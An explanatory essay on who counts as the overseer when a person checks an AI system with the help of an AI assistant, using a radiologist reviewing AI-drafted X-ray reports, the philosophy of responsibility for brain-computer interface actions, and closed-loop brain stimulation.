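# Who is the overseer when human judgment runs through an AI assistant?

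## What does it mean to oversee an AI through an AI assistant?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk, in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law calls for it. The paper applies this definition to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

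An organisation may give a person who oversees one AI another AI as an adviser. The advisory AI recommends, summarises or drafts, while the person formally decides. The person then sees the case, reasons about it and settles it partly through the assistant. The two are tightly coupled when they continuously shape each other's next step, so that their contributions become hard to separate. It is then unclear whose judgment is checking the overseen AI and who is responsible for the result.

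Three bodies of research are relevant to overseeing an AI through an AI assistant. Philosophers and lawyers have studied brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record brain signals and turn them into commands for a machine. Their hardest cases involve closed-loop devices, which read the user's state, act on it, read the result and adjust without waiting for a person. Psychologists have studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. Other researchers study how people check automated advice. They distinguish automation bias, the tendency to follow such advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, from automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been reliable. One way to measure an overseer's performance is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and see whether the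 overseer catches them.

### A radiologist, an AI reading and an assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an AI system that reads chest X-rays and drafts a report on each. A radiologist must approve the draft before it enters the patient's record. She works with a second program, the assistant, which summarises the patient's history, highlights parts of the image and recommends whether to approve, amend or reject the draft.

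Most of this exists. *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026) reports that the US regulator's authorised list includes 1,039 AI tools for medical imaging, nearly 80% of all the AI devices on it. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the same regulator has given that designation to a program that drafts the text of chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up review but is not an approval.

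The closest real counterpart is a study of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two junior radiologists reported on each patient separately, one writing alone and the other editing an AI draft. A senior radiologist then reviewed, revised and finalised the reports. The juniors with drafts took 120.6 seconds on average, 18.3% less than the 147.6 seconds taken by those without, and expert evaluators gave their reports a higher mean quality score (4.36 against 4.12). This is a good result for the hospitals' workload but weak evidence about oversight, because the study's main outcomes (quality, preference, agreement and time) pool cases with good and bad drafts and don't measure how often the juniors caught a wrong draft.

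Some of the AI's drafts would be wrong. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, covers a large study of a chest X-ray system in which readers judged that the AI's preliminary reports missed a finding in 18.5% of ratings, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' own reports. So the overseer in the running case has about as many missed findings to correct as she would in a colleague's reports.

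How closely the assistant works with her can vary a great deal:

- Advice after: she reads the image and records a verdict, and only then sees the assistant's.
- Advice first: the assistant's verdict is already on the screen when she opens the case.
- The selecting assistant: it also picks which earlier scans, which notes and which region of the image she sees.
- The adaptive assistant: it adjusts its highlights and wording to what she has accepted or dismissed before, while her own eye adjusts to the highlights.
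- The brain device: a closed-loop device reads signals that go with attention from her brain, stimulates the brain when attention drops, reads the effect and adjusts.

The brain device is hypothetical for radiologists, but it is a useful example because it would change the person making the judgment, while a highlight or summary changes the evidence she sees.

### Gates and switches

Writers on oversight often describe the human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can never deliver an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process delivers decisions every time when left to itself, but the person could intervene to prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself.

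The difference between approving an action and vetoing it can look tiny on a screen. Older scales of automation rank systems by how much authority the machine has, and on one well-known scale a computer that acts if the human approves is one step below a computer that acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that this step gives the human a different kind of role. If the draft report waits for the radiologist's signature, she is a gate. If it goes out after ten minutes unless she stops it, she is a switch, though her daily work may be much the same. When she falls behind, reports pile up in the first case and go out unread in the second.

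The overseer may watch the system live, review its logs every week and adjust it, or set limits before it runs. Only live intervention can change the decision at hand, because review and advance limits affect later decisions.

A person's role depends on how one defines the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for route choices. The radiologist is a gate for each released report. If the process is the drafting system's operation over several months, she may also be a switch, provided that she can get its settings changed or have the hospital suspend it when she notices a pattern of misses.

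A person can occupy any of these positions without doing anything useful in it. Baum and Laux therefore define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They infer that oversight belongs on the loop, meaning that an overseer, in that role, stands outside the chain that produces the decision. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without real judgment is part of that chain.

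In the running case, this means the radiologist's signature does not make her an overseer, even though most people would point to it as the human check. She becomes one only if she also watches the process from outside it, and then her two roles are in tension. Baum and Laux treat this "role duality" as a design problem that independent reviewers at other levels of the organisation can ease.

The line may not be so clear. A well-prepared radiologist who reads a bad draft and refuses to sign it has monitored, intervened and reduced a risk, which is all the wording of the definition requires. Only the further claim that oversight is external to the decision excludes her. Gaube and colleagues, who include both Baum and Laux, count a radiologist who corrects an AI report on a single patient as doing oversight in real time. They reconcile this with the rest of the account by treating "user" and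 "overseer" as roles that one person may fill together. On either reading, a signature alone is not evidence of oversight.

### Whose judgment is it?

Two people in the same causal position can reach their judgments in different ways. Baum and Laux call oversight complementary when the person and the system each form a view and somebody then combines the two. They call it hybrid when the person thinks through the system's representations, which become part of the person's perception or reasoning. The distinction draws on the philosophy of the extended mind, according to which a tool can be part of someone's thinking.

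Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. If so, the arrangement is complementary. If the judgment could not have had the same content without the system's representations, it is hybrid. This question is separate from the one about gates and switches, so there are four combinations, and they give an example of each.

| | Complementary | Hybrid |
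|---|---|---|
| In the loop (gate) | A judge weighs a reoffending risk score beside legal reasoning and personal knowledge of the case | A surgeon operates through an augmented-reality overlay that marks tissue boundaries and risk zones |
| On the loop (switch) | An operator watches a fleet of autonomous warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in on the strength of an independent assessment | An intensive-care clinician supervises an early-warning system after long use has reshaped the clinician's idea of a dangerous course |

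The surgeon's case is the easier one. Some of the boundaries are visible only with the overlay, so the surgeon cannot judge them without it. The clinician's case is harder and matters more for oversight. The system issues alerts without the clinician, who can override them. But the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger has come, over time, from the system's predictions, and it persists even when the clinician overrules an alert. The correction is therefore hybrid too. Checking a system requires some ability to assess it independently, and Baum and Laux recognise that such entanglement erodes this ability.

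The test's weakness is the phrase "in principle". A radiologist who reads "probable nodule, upper left" and then sees a nodule could in principle have found it alone, so her judgment counts as complementary, even though the AI's output may have influenced what she saw. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the anchoring effect, in which seeing a system's output first makes people selectively aware of information that agrees with it. Their example is a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant, which is almost exactly the case in the table's complementary cell. For oversight, a judgment is independent if the person could have reached it by means other than the system being checked. Passing the test shows that such means were available, but not that the person used them.

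The running case involves two AI systems, the assistant and the one that wrote the draft, and the test has to be run for each. When the assistant selects what the radiologist sees, her judgment may depend on that selection, which makes it hybrid with respect to the assistant. Her judgment might still be independent of the AI that wrote the draft, but only if the two systems do not share a model, training data or blind spots. If one company builds both on the same model, relying on the assistant comes close to relying on the AI she is supposed to check.

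The brain device shows another limit of the test. It adds nothing to the radiologist's understanding of the scan and only keeps her alert. She could have formed the same judgment unaided on a better day, so the test classes her judgment as complementary, although few people would call the coupling loose. The test covers only representations, but a person can be influenced in other ways, so a fuller test has to include the state of the person who judges.

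### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four things a person needs to achieve it. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The third condition is self-control, which means being able to choose any of the open courses of action and follow through, including by staying focused on the task. The fourth is fitting intentions, which are intentions that suit the role, so the overseer has to want to reduce the risk.

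An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a sufficient degree, and what suffices varies with the setting. Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. If they are right, whether oversight works and whether the overseer can fairly be blamed are largely the same question, and an assistant that makes oversight less effective also makes it less fair to blame the overseer.

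Tight coupling affects the overseer's epistemic access most, and can either improve or reduce it. A good summary may bring up an old scan that the radiologist would never have opened, and Sterz and colleagues list tools that preselect outputs for review among the things that can help an overseer. But selection also limits what she can know. If the assistant crops out the region with the tumour, she has no cue that anything is missing. Anchoring adds to the problem when she sees the assistant's advice before forming her own judgment.

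An overseer who can always press "reject" may still lack causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn about pseudo-options, which only seem to let a person influence the system. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as an AI's help narrows a person's choices. Their 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. Participants could also reject all the actions, but few did. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

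People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, less like its cause, and less well informed. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options. Faas and colleagues are partly reassured by this, since it suggests that software may remove bad options without making people feel like bystanders, so long as a meaningful choice remains. But over the first nine situations, only the group with one option was more accurate, so the help improved safety only where it left the person nothing to decide. The participants were not trained overseers, and they reported how responsible they felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Still, an assistant that makes "approve" the only practical button would put the radiologist in much the same position as the people with one option.

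An overseer's self-control suffers when the system is reliable. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". This is likely with the adaptive assistant, which is built to produce fewer suggestions that its user would dismiss. If the brain device's stimulation keeps a tired radiologist attentive to the image, it arguably strengthens her self-control. But if the same device were tuned to shorten her hesitation over doubtful drafts, it would weaken her self-control, and she might not be able to tell the difference.

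The job around the overseer puts their intentions at greater risk than the coupling with an AI assistant does. Someone who must oversee the same AI they use to get their work done has two aims that can conflict. Sterz and colleagues add that if overriding a system means filing a report, a person without a ready explanation may let a wrong output stand. An assistant would have the same effect if people could agree with one click but had to fill in a form to disagree. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a later study that takes up the four conditions, concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

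Of the four, then, tight coupling threatens epistemic access first and self-control soon after. The overseer tends to keep causal power formally, but it is of little use without epistemic access. For example, a radiologist who does not know that the draft is wrong has no reason to press "reject".

### The candidates

There are four candidates for overseer. The obvious one is the person. The radiologist has the training and signs the report, and Baum and Laux explicitly define the overseer as a human. But if she could not have reached her judgment without the assistant, one may prefer to treat the two together as the overseer. This fits hybrid judgment better, but it includes something that cannot be held accountable.

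The makers of the two programs are the third candidate. They set what the assistant highlights and the confidence level required for highlighting, so they have causal power over every case but don't know the particulars of any. The deploying institution, here the hospital, buys the programs, trains the radiologist and decides how many minutes she has for each image. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, hold that both have duties alongside the overseer's: the maker must supply a system that people can oversee, and the institution must appoint a competent overseer. Sterz and colleagues' account also allows several agents to share responsibility for one risk if each meets the conditions. For simplicity, it leaves out group responsibility, so it does not yet cover the person and the assistant as a group.

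Four terms describe what a candidate might owe when the check fails:

- Responsibility, in the moral sense of Sterz and colleagues, belongs to an agent who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to an outcome.
- Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct; Baum and colleagues use "answerability" for a closely related idea and stress that a person can owe an answer without deserving blame.
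- Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm by punishment or compensation, and it can exist without moral blame.
- A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that one cannot fairly hold anybody responsible, typically because nobody had enough control over it or could foresee it.

Suppose the assistant crops a tumour out of the image, and the radiologist approves a draft that misses it. She owes the patient an explanation because she signed the draft, and the hospital may owe compensation. Whether she is responsible depends on whether she could have known that part of the image was missing. If she could not, and neither the makers nor the hospital had the knowledge and control needed to be responsible, then there is a responsibility gap, because no one is responsible for the harm to the patient.

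## Who acts when a brain-computer interface carries out an intention?

When a radiologist signs a report that software helped write, it is hard to separate her contribution from the software's. A brain-computer interface raises the same problem, but it is easier to follow because we can trace a signal from the user's brain to a movement and ask at each step what the person decided and what the machine did.

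### From brain signal to movement

Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, divide a BCI into four elements. With the movement itself added, the chain has five steps:

1. Signal: the user produces brain activity. In an active BCI she does this deliberately, often by imagining a movement. In a reactive BCI she attends to one of several flashing symbols, and her brain responds about 300 milliseconds after the one she wants. A passive BCI monitors states such as workload, and she need do nothing.
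2. Recording: electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it pick up the activity.
3. Decoding: software extracts the relevant features of the signal and classifies them, for example as an imagined movement of the right hand.
4. Command: software turns the classification into an instruction.
5. Movement: an arm, wheelchair, cursor or speech synthesiser carries out the instruction, and the user usually sees or hears the result and adjusts.

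The machine starts to add content at the decoding step, where a classifier infers what the user probably wants from a noisy signal. She can't watch or steer that inference. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, discuss BrainCom, a European project to build a device that turns vividly imagined speech into sound. Such a device may add more content by using a statistical language model, which estimates how likely one word is to follow another, to fill gaps and correct improbable sequences. The device can then say something the user didn't mean even if every stage faithfully represents the one before it. Maslen and Rainey call this faithfulness between stages technical accuracy, and use semantic accuracy for a match between the output and what the user wanted to say.

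Machines also contribute at the last two steps. One brain-controlled wheelchair accepts four commands (forward, stop, left and right) and combines them with its sensor readings to follow walls and steer around obstacles by itself. In an experiment with a robotic arm, a participant drank coffee from a bottle by triggering one of four preset hand actions. The phase of the task and the position of the hand determined which action the hand performed.

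How much the machine determines depends on the kind of command it accepts. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes goal selection from process control. In goal selection, the user commands "drive to the bathroom" and the machine works out the rest. In process control, she steers by repeating "right, right, right", which is much more tiring. Engineers are also working on devices that predict what the user wants and start moving before she gives any command, so that she would not even start the movement herself.

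### Sam and Bob

*When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) begins with Sam punching Alex in the head during a heated argument and then saying he didn't intend to. Few people would excuse him, because he controlled his arm and should have foreseen what a punch would do.

Bob has a robotic arm, which he moves by vividly imagining the movement. He too punches Alex during an argument and says he didn't intend to, but his claim is harder to dismiss. Bob may have meant to punch Alex. He may instead have pictured the punch involuntarily, as an angry person might, or the decoder may have misclassified another signal as a command.

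Rainey and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of control. Executive control is control over goals, such as getting the cup, and implementational control is control over execution, such as adjusting one's reach and grip along the way. Sam has both. Bob has no control over the decoding, and if he has a "smart" arm with its own sensors, the arm also takes over part of the execution. He also has less control over the goal when software has to interpret it. In an extreme example from an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post, a brain-controlled robot sent out for groceries with a carelessly framed goal mows down 40 people at the deli counter.

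A further difficulty lies between the goal and its execution. A person can intend to make coffee the whole time she is reading a paper and then, at some point, get up and make it. Nobody knows what in the brain marks that point, so nobody can build a decoder that reliably waits for it. Rainey and colleagues conclude that there is a ceiling on how much control a BCI can give, however skilled its user. They add four more practical limits:

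- A BCI is difficult and slow to master.
- It sometimes acts involuntarily, because the brain states that trigger it can occur involuntarily.
- The user's control is only ever partial, because the device's processing partly determines the output.
- The outcomes are not always predictable.

These limits make the device unreliable, which counts both for and against Bob. They seem to excuse him, but he knows about them, or ought to, and someone who uses a machine he knows he can't fully control may be reckless. Rainey and colleagues compare him with an untrained driver. It makes little sense to criticise such a driver for choosing the wrong gear, but one can criticise him for getting behind the wheel.

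### Nina and Rick

To resolve this, Rainey and colleagues introduce two users of a brain-controlled wheelchair. Nina has a severe physical disability and relies on the chair for everyday life. Rick can walk but uses the chair because he enjoys the technology. Each accidentally injures a bystander.

"Accidentally" can mean several things. If Nina saw the bystander but couldn't correct the chair in time, or if the BCI malfunctioned, she seems blameless. If she missed the bystander because controlling the chair took all her attention, she is possibly responsible and may need more training. If she failed to consider that she might hit someone, she is responsible. They argue that Rick is more blameworthy than Nina for each accident because he had no need to take the risk. They also borrow the idea of "reasonable adjustment" from British employment law, which obliges employers to accommodate disabled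 workers, and extend it to blame. On their view, people should judge Nina with some allowance for the fact that she can't act in this way without the device.

Nina and Rick may differ in more than need. Vukov and Rempala (2020), in *BCI-Mediated Action, Blame, and Responsibility*, accept the paper's conclusions but list other factors that affect how much blame is proportionate. Nina has presumably had weeks of training, while Rick may have had none. A flippant user also attracts more blame than a remorseful one. Isolating the effect of need therefore requires giving Rick the same training and remorse as Nina, and having the same decoding fault cause both accidents.

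Rick's ride then looks worse only if riding the chair at all was an unreasonable risk, and it might not have been. Plenty of people drive cars for pleasure, which is not reckless in itself. Whether a risk is reckless depends on how large it is and how good the reason for taking it is, and we can't tell from the story how large Rick's risk was.

The two cases do help with the tension, though, because they show that the excuse and the charge of recklessness apply to different acts. If the decoder failed, both users are excused for the movement that injured the bystander, because they could not prevent it, but they could still have been reckless in deciding earlier to use the chair in that place. Nina's need for the chair gives her no more control over the movement. It does help to justify her decision to use the chair, though it may not justify taking it through a crowded market at full speed.

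### Is a BCI just a complicated tool?

Steinert and colleagues ask whether what a BCI does is the user's action. Philosophers call an action basic if you don't do it by doing something else. Raising an arm is normally basic, while driving a car is not, because you drive by steering and changing gear. They argue that every action through an active or reactive BCI is non-basic. Bob, for example, can raise his robotic arm only by first imagining that he raises it.

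This alone doesn't reduce his responsibility, since people regularly answer for non-basic actions such as driving. But it does add a causal step that can go wrong. On the standard philosophical theory, a movement is an action only if the person's intention causes it in the right way. Suppose a man intends to shoot a sheriff, and the thought makes him so nervous that his finger cramps on the trigger. His intention caused the shot, but on this theory the shooting wasn't an action he performed.

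He lacked control, which Steinert and colleagues divide into three kinds. Executory control is the power to start a movement, guidance control is the power to direct it as it unfolds, and veto control is the power to stop it. They suggest that a movement can be someone's action if the person has either of the first two, but that a veto alone is not enough. If a device predicts what its user wants and starts by itself, and she could only have stopped it, the movement is not her action, though it may be an omission. By contrast, the user of an active BCI has to give a conscious, effortful command to start, which people rarely do when they reach for a glass. In that respect, some BCI movements are more deliberate than ordinary ones.

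In *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, Rathkopf (2024) argues that it is confused to require an engineer to establish whether the arm decoded Bob's intention correctly before anyone can decide whether he is culpable. On this view, moral culpability for BCI action should be judged as it would be for action with an ordinary, if complex, tool. Bob's case gives this view some support. His arm responds to vivid imagining, so if he pictured the punch without meaning it, the decoder could work perfectly and the arm could still throw a punch he never intended. And a decoding error wouldn't clear him if he knew that the arm misfired when he was angry and went looking for an argument anyway. The important questions are what he intended, what he knew and what care one could expect of him, as they would be for a man with a chainsaw. Decoding records would still be useful evidence of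 what he intended, particularly if the only other evidence is his word.

Steinert and colleagues resist calling a BCI "simply another tool". Someone who uses a hammer moves a hand, and we can describe the hand's movement separately from the hammer's. A BCI user makes no bodily movement to describe. Steinert and colleagues leave open whether this matters morally. It probably matters more for proof than for blame, since witnesses can see what a hand did but not what a BCI user imagined. Wolkenstein and colleagues mention a comparison with the owner of a domestic animal, who can't always predict what the animal will do but is still responsible for the results, to an extent that depends on the owner's knowledge and character. This comparison may fit a decoder that keeps learning better than the hammer comparison does.

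### Plans, idle thoughts and luck

Even if a BCI is a tool, it can respond to thoughts that would otherwise have had no effect on anyone. Miller's *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* examines how this affects blame. Moral luck occurs when the blame a person deserves depends partly on things outside their control. If two people drive equally recklessly and only one happens to hit a pedestrian, many would blame that driver more.

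Miller first sets aside an easy case. Paul, who has BCI-controlled arms, is bored in a meeting and finds himself imagining that he throws his water in a colleague's face, and one of the arms throws it. Paul didn't choose to imagine this, so he isn't to blame for the throw.

In the harder case, Terry and Barry are each standing on a skyscraper with a business rival. Terry plans to push his rival off at a later date, but has a crisis of conscience and drops the plan. Barry forms the same plan and would have dropped it too, but his BCI treats it as a command to act immediately, and his prosthetic arms push the rival to his death. Unlike Paul, Barry formed his plan voluntarily, and he had learned in training that BCIs can make this error. He seems more blameworthy than Terry, although their cases differ only in the device's error.

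A second problem concerns punishment. Jerry drives to work in a car with faulty steering that occasionally makes it veer to the right. He can't afford the repair and has no other way to get to work. One evening the car veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter, because the death was a foreseeable result of driving that car. Barry's rival also died because of a known fault, so Barry seems to deserve punishment too, while Terry deserves none.

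Miller solves both problems by denying that Barry is blameworthy for the death. Barry could have foreseen it, but one couldn't reasonably expect him to. He would have had to monitor every passing plan, all day, in case the device misread it, whereas Jerry only had to remember that his car was dangerous. BCIs are already tiring to use. In a study of a BCI spelling device, participants in four of eight focus groups worried about mental fatigue, and those in five said that everyday interruptions, such as a ringing phone or an ice maker dropping ice, made it hard to concentrate.

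Watching only for murderous plans would hardly burden Barry, but Miller argues that there are too many mundane plans that could go wrong in the same way. Carrie, for example, means to submit a fraudulent tax return after she has answered a text message, and her prosthetic hand submits it at once, before her guilt can return and stop her. The argument is persuasive about Carrie but less so about Barry, because a plan to kill someone is rare and easy to notice. Miller concedes in a note that violent plans could be treated differently. On the main view, Barry should feel agent-regret, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for the particular pain of having caused a harm through one's own agency without being at fault.

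This account also explains the role of the user's need for the device more clearly than the story of Nina and Rick did. Miller accepts that we may ask extraordinary caution of a hobbyist while he uses the device, but not of a disabled person throughout her life. So need matters partly because it determines how long the user must be careful. By the same reasoning, we could ask Nina to take special care for the minute she spends crossing a busy pavement.

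Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, describes an error that can occur even when the user is attentive and the plan is sound. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink brain implant, plays computer chess by imagining where the cursor should go. Suppose he is choosing between moving a pawn to d3 and moving it to d4, and pictures each in turn. Overlapping brain areas are active whether he imagines a move to consider it or to carry it out, and Mehta reports that no known neural marker separates the two. The device might therefore play d4 while he is still considering his options. Mehta calls such a move voluntary but unintentional, because Arbaugh was deliberately imagining moves but had not decided on that one.

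If intended moves are more vivid than others, engineers could set the device to ignore the fainter ones. Mehta replies that vividness varies greatly between people, that nobody has shown it to be a reliable sign of intention, and that each user would need long training to work with a higher threshold. The argument is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often such errors happen. They may be rare in chess, where a player can usually correct a drifting cursor before clicking. With a robotic arm or a voice, the user has no such chance to correct an error unless designers build in a pause.

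### What a veto costs

Wolkenstein and colleagues argue that BCI users should have a right of veto, such as an emergency stop, because they can't see how the algorithm reaches its results. A veto can work like the gate or the switch described earlier. With a gate, a speech device would play each sentence privately to the user and wait for approval before saying it aloud. With a switch, it would speak at once and let the user cut it off.

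Approval in advance gives better protection but takes time. Rainey and colleagues expect that it would make speech slower than normal conversation. A robotic arm might describe each movement to the user before making it. But controlling such an arm is already exhausting, and the extra step could make it too slow for urgent actions, such as grabbing a child who is about to step into the road.

A stop command is less burdensome but also less effective, because the user has to notice the error in time, and by then the first words may be out. She also needs a way to give the command. With a reactive BCI, she can stop attending to the symbol. With an active one, it is less clear how she would cancel an intention the device has already picked up, and a stop command that passes through the same decoder can fail along with it. Steinert and colleagues therefore want users to be able to stop the device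 through some other channel.

Whether Bob could veto the punch also affects how much he is to blame. If he had two seconds to stop it and let it land, it hardly matters whether he started it. If he had a tenth of a second, the stop button was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which would make him look responsible without giving him any control.

### The radiologist and the draft

Maslen and Rainey compare speech BCIs with predictive texting, in which software suggests or corrects words but the writer sees them and must press "send". They conclude that the texter has far more control than the BCI user. A radiologist who approves an assistant's drafts is in the texter's position. She can edit, refuse or release a draft, so she has guidance, veto and executory control, at least formally. By the standard of Steinert and colleagues, releasing the report is her action even if software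 wrote every word, but she may not have checked it.

On Maslen and Rainey's account of speech, people often start a sentence with only a hazy intention, such as to disagree, and find out what they want to say by saying it. A BCI user who speaks this way has no finished sentence in mind to compare with the output, and may be unable to tell whether the device changed anything. A radiologist who opens the AI's draft before forming her own reading has the same difficulty. She may agree with "no acute abnormality" without knowing whether she would have written it. Maslen and Rainey also distinguish responsibility for an output from ownership of it, which requires that the content represent the speaker's views. The radiologist could be responsible for a sentence in the report that never represented hers.

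The same tension between excuse and recklessness arises here. If everyone knows that some drafts are wrong, a single miss is more understandable, but signing without looking is worse. Miller's excuse is weaker for her than for Barry, though, because she has to check drafts only during a shift, as part of her job, while he would have to watch his own thoughts for as long as he is awake. The excuse becomes somewhat stronger if the hospital gives her too little time for each image.

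One weakness of the analogy is that a radiologist needs her AI assistant less than a BCI user needs the BCI's algorithm. Wolkenstein and colleagues point out that a bank can decide on a loan without an algorithm, whereas a BCI user can't simply do without one, because it is part of the action itself. The radiologist can read an X-ray unaided, which puts her closer to Rick than to Nina. However, if the hospital sets her workload on the assumption that she will use the assistant, she has little choice, and any recklessness may lie in the hospital's decision. And if her judgment has become hybrid, so that she could not have reached it without the software, the assistant is no longer as replaceable as the bank's algorithm.

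The largest difference is that a BCI makes errors about what its user intends, on which she is usually the best authority, while the assistant makes errors about the patient's lungs, on which the radiologist has no such authority. A faulty BCI therefore mainly takes away causal power. Bob knows at once that he didn't mean to punch Alex, so a veto is useful to him if he has time to use it. A faulty assistant mainly reduces epistemic access, since the radiologist can hold a draft back for an hour and still not see what is wrong with it.

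## What changes when the device also steers the person using it?

If Bob's robotic arm throws a punch, he can compare the punch with what he meant to do. A device that stimulates the brain makes that comparison harder, because it may change what its user wants or how she feels about the result.

### How a closed-loop stimulator works

Deep brain stimulation sends electric pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. With an open-loop device, a clinician chooses the settings, and the device stimulates constantly or on a schedule until someone changes them. A closed-loop device instead adjusts the stimulation itself, based on the brain activity it records (Dasgupta, Schönau and colleagues, 2021, *Does Closed-Loop DBS for Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders Raise Salient Authenticity Concerns?*). An epilepsy device, for example, detects the pattern that precedes a seizure and delivers pulses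 to stop the seizure. According to *On The Verge of the Hybrid Mind* (Soekadar, Chandler and colleagues, 2021), more than 1,700 people with epilepsy had received such an implant since 2013.

Depression is harder to treat this way because it has no well-established brain signal. Constant stimulation has had mixed results. The review *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes two large trials that ended early because interim analyses found no significant difference between active stimulation and the control. Fitting the device to each patient and stimulating only when the patient's state calls for it might help.

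Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, did this for a 36-year-old woman. Several combinations of antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had failed to help her. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Finding a signal: they recorded from ten temporary electrodes for ten days while she rated her symptoms. Fast "gamma" activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was enough to pick out her worse periods with 77% accuracy.
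2. Finding a target: they stimulated several regions and found one, in the brain's reward pathway, where pulses consistently improved her symptoms.
3. Closing the loop: they implanted a permanent device with one lead in each place. Whenever gamma activity crossed a threshold, the device delivered six seconds of stimulation.
4. Setting a limit: the device detected the signal 468 times a day on average, so they capped treatment at 300 bursts, or 30 minutes in total, to protect her sleep.

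The patient's score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in the first 12 days of treatment. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. The study had only one patient, and the clinicians sometimes knew when the stimulation was on, so it shows that such a loop can work but not how often it would.

The six-second bursts were too weak for her to feel. When the researchers doubled the current or moved the stimulation, she noticed it, and on some trials it helped her less. So at a good setting for treating her depression, she had no way of knowing when the device was acting and could not have vetoed a particular burst, however much time she had.

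### Grief at a funeral

Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a patient with a closed-loop mood device who goes to a funeral and finds he can't cry. He can't adjust the device, and he may not be able to tell whether his calm comes from the stimulation or from himself.

In Karlis (2021), *A brain implant that zaps away negative thoughts raises thorny ethical questions*, the ethicist Frederic Gilbert raises the same worry about the kind of device Scangos and colleagues tested. Feeling low is normal at a funeral, and a system that responds to a biomarker can't detect whether a feeling suits the occasion. The philosopher Laura Specker Sullivan is less concerned. She compares such devices to antidepressants, which relieve lethargy and low mood without making patients think any particular thing. Andrew Krystal, a psychiatrist on the research team, says the goal was to eliminate the woman's depression,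 not to make her happy.

The comparison with antidepressants is fair up to a point. People also worry that pills make them less themselves, and the funeral is only a thought experiment. But a daily pill delivers the same dose whether or not someone is at a funeral, while a closed-loop device acts when it detects its signal. If grief and depression produce the same signal, the device will act most often at the funeral. Whether they do is an empirical question. In the woman's case, the number of detections tracked her ratings of anxiety almost as closely as her ratings of depression, which suggests that the signal wasn't specific to depression.

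Patients already find it difficult to tell depression from everyday sadness. A psychologist who works with people receiving brain stimulation for depression told Science News, for *What’s it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?*, that they often discuss the difference. Dasgupta and colleagues add that a device trained on people who have never experienced racial injustice might treat someone's anger about it as a symptom.

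If the man at the funeral is later asked whether his device is taking too much away, he will have to answer in a mood the device helped produce. Soekadar and colleagues describe a patient with Parkinson's disease whose behaviour became crude, irritable and sexualised during stimulation, and who regarded the changes as voluntary and welcome. A young man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder became euphoric and wanted to stay that way, but his doctors refused because they doubted his ability to decide and saw signs of addiction. Soekadar and colleagues ask whether the judgment that counts in such cases should be that of the original person or that of the person combined with the device.

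The main difference from Bob's case is that the patient with Parkinson's disease welcomed the change in himself, whereas Bob disowned the punch. A stop button does little if the user no longer wants to press it.

### Judging from an earlier state

One response is to let the person decide in advance. Rainey and Erden point out in *Correcting the Brain?* (2020) that a closed-loop device already does something like this, though not in a way that helps. Someone chooses a desired state when calibrating the device, and the device keeps returning the user to it. The user may have less room to change her mind than a driver who decides to turn round, because the device maintains the state in which she would have to reconsider.

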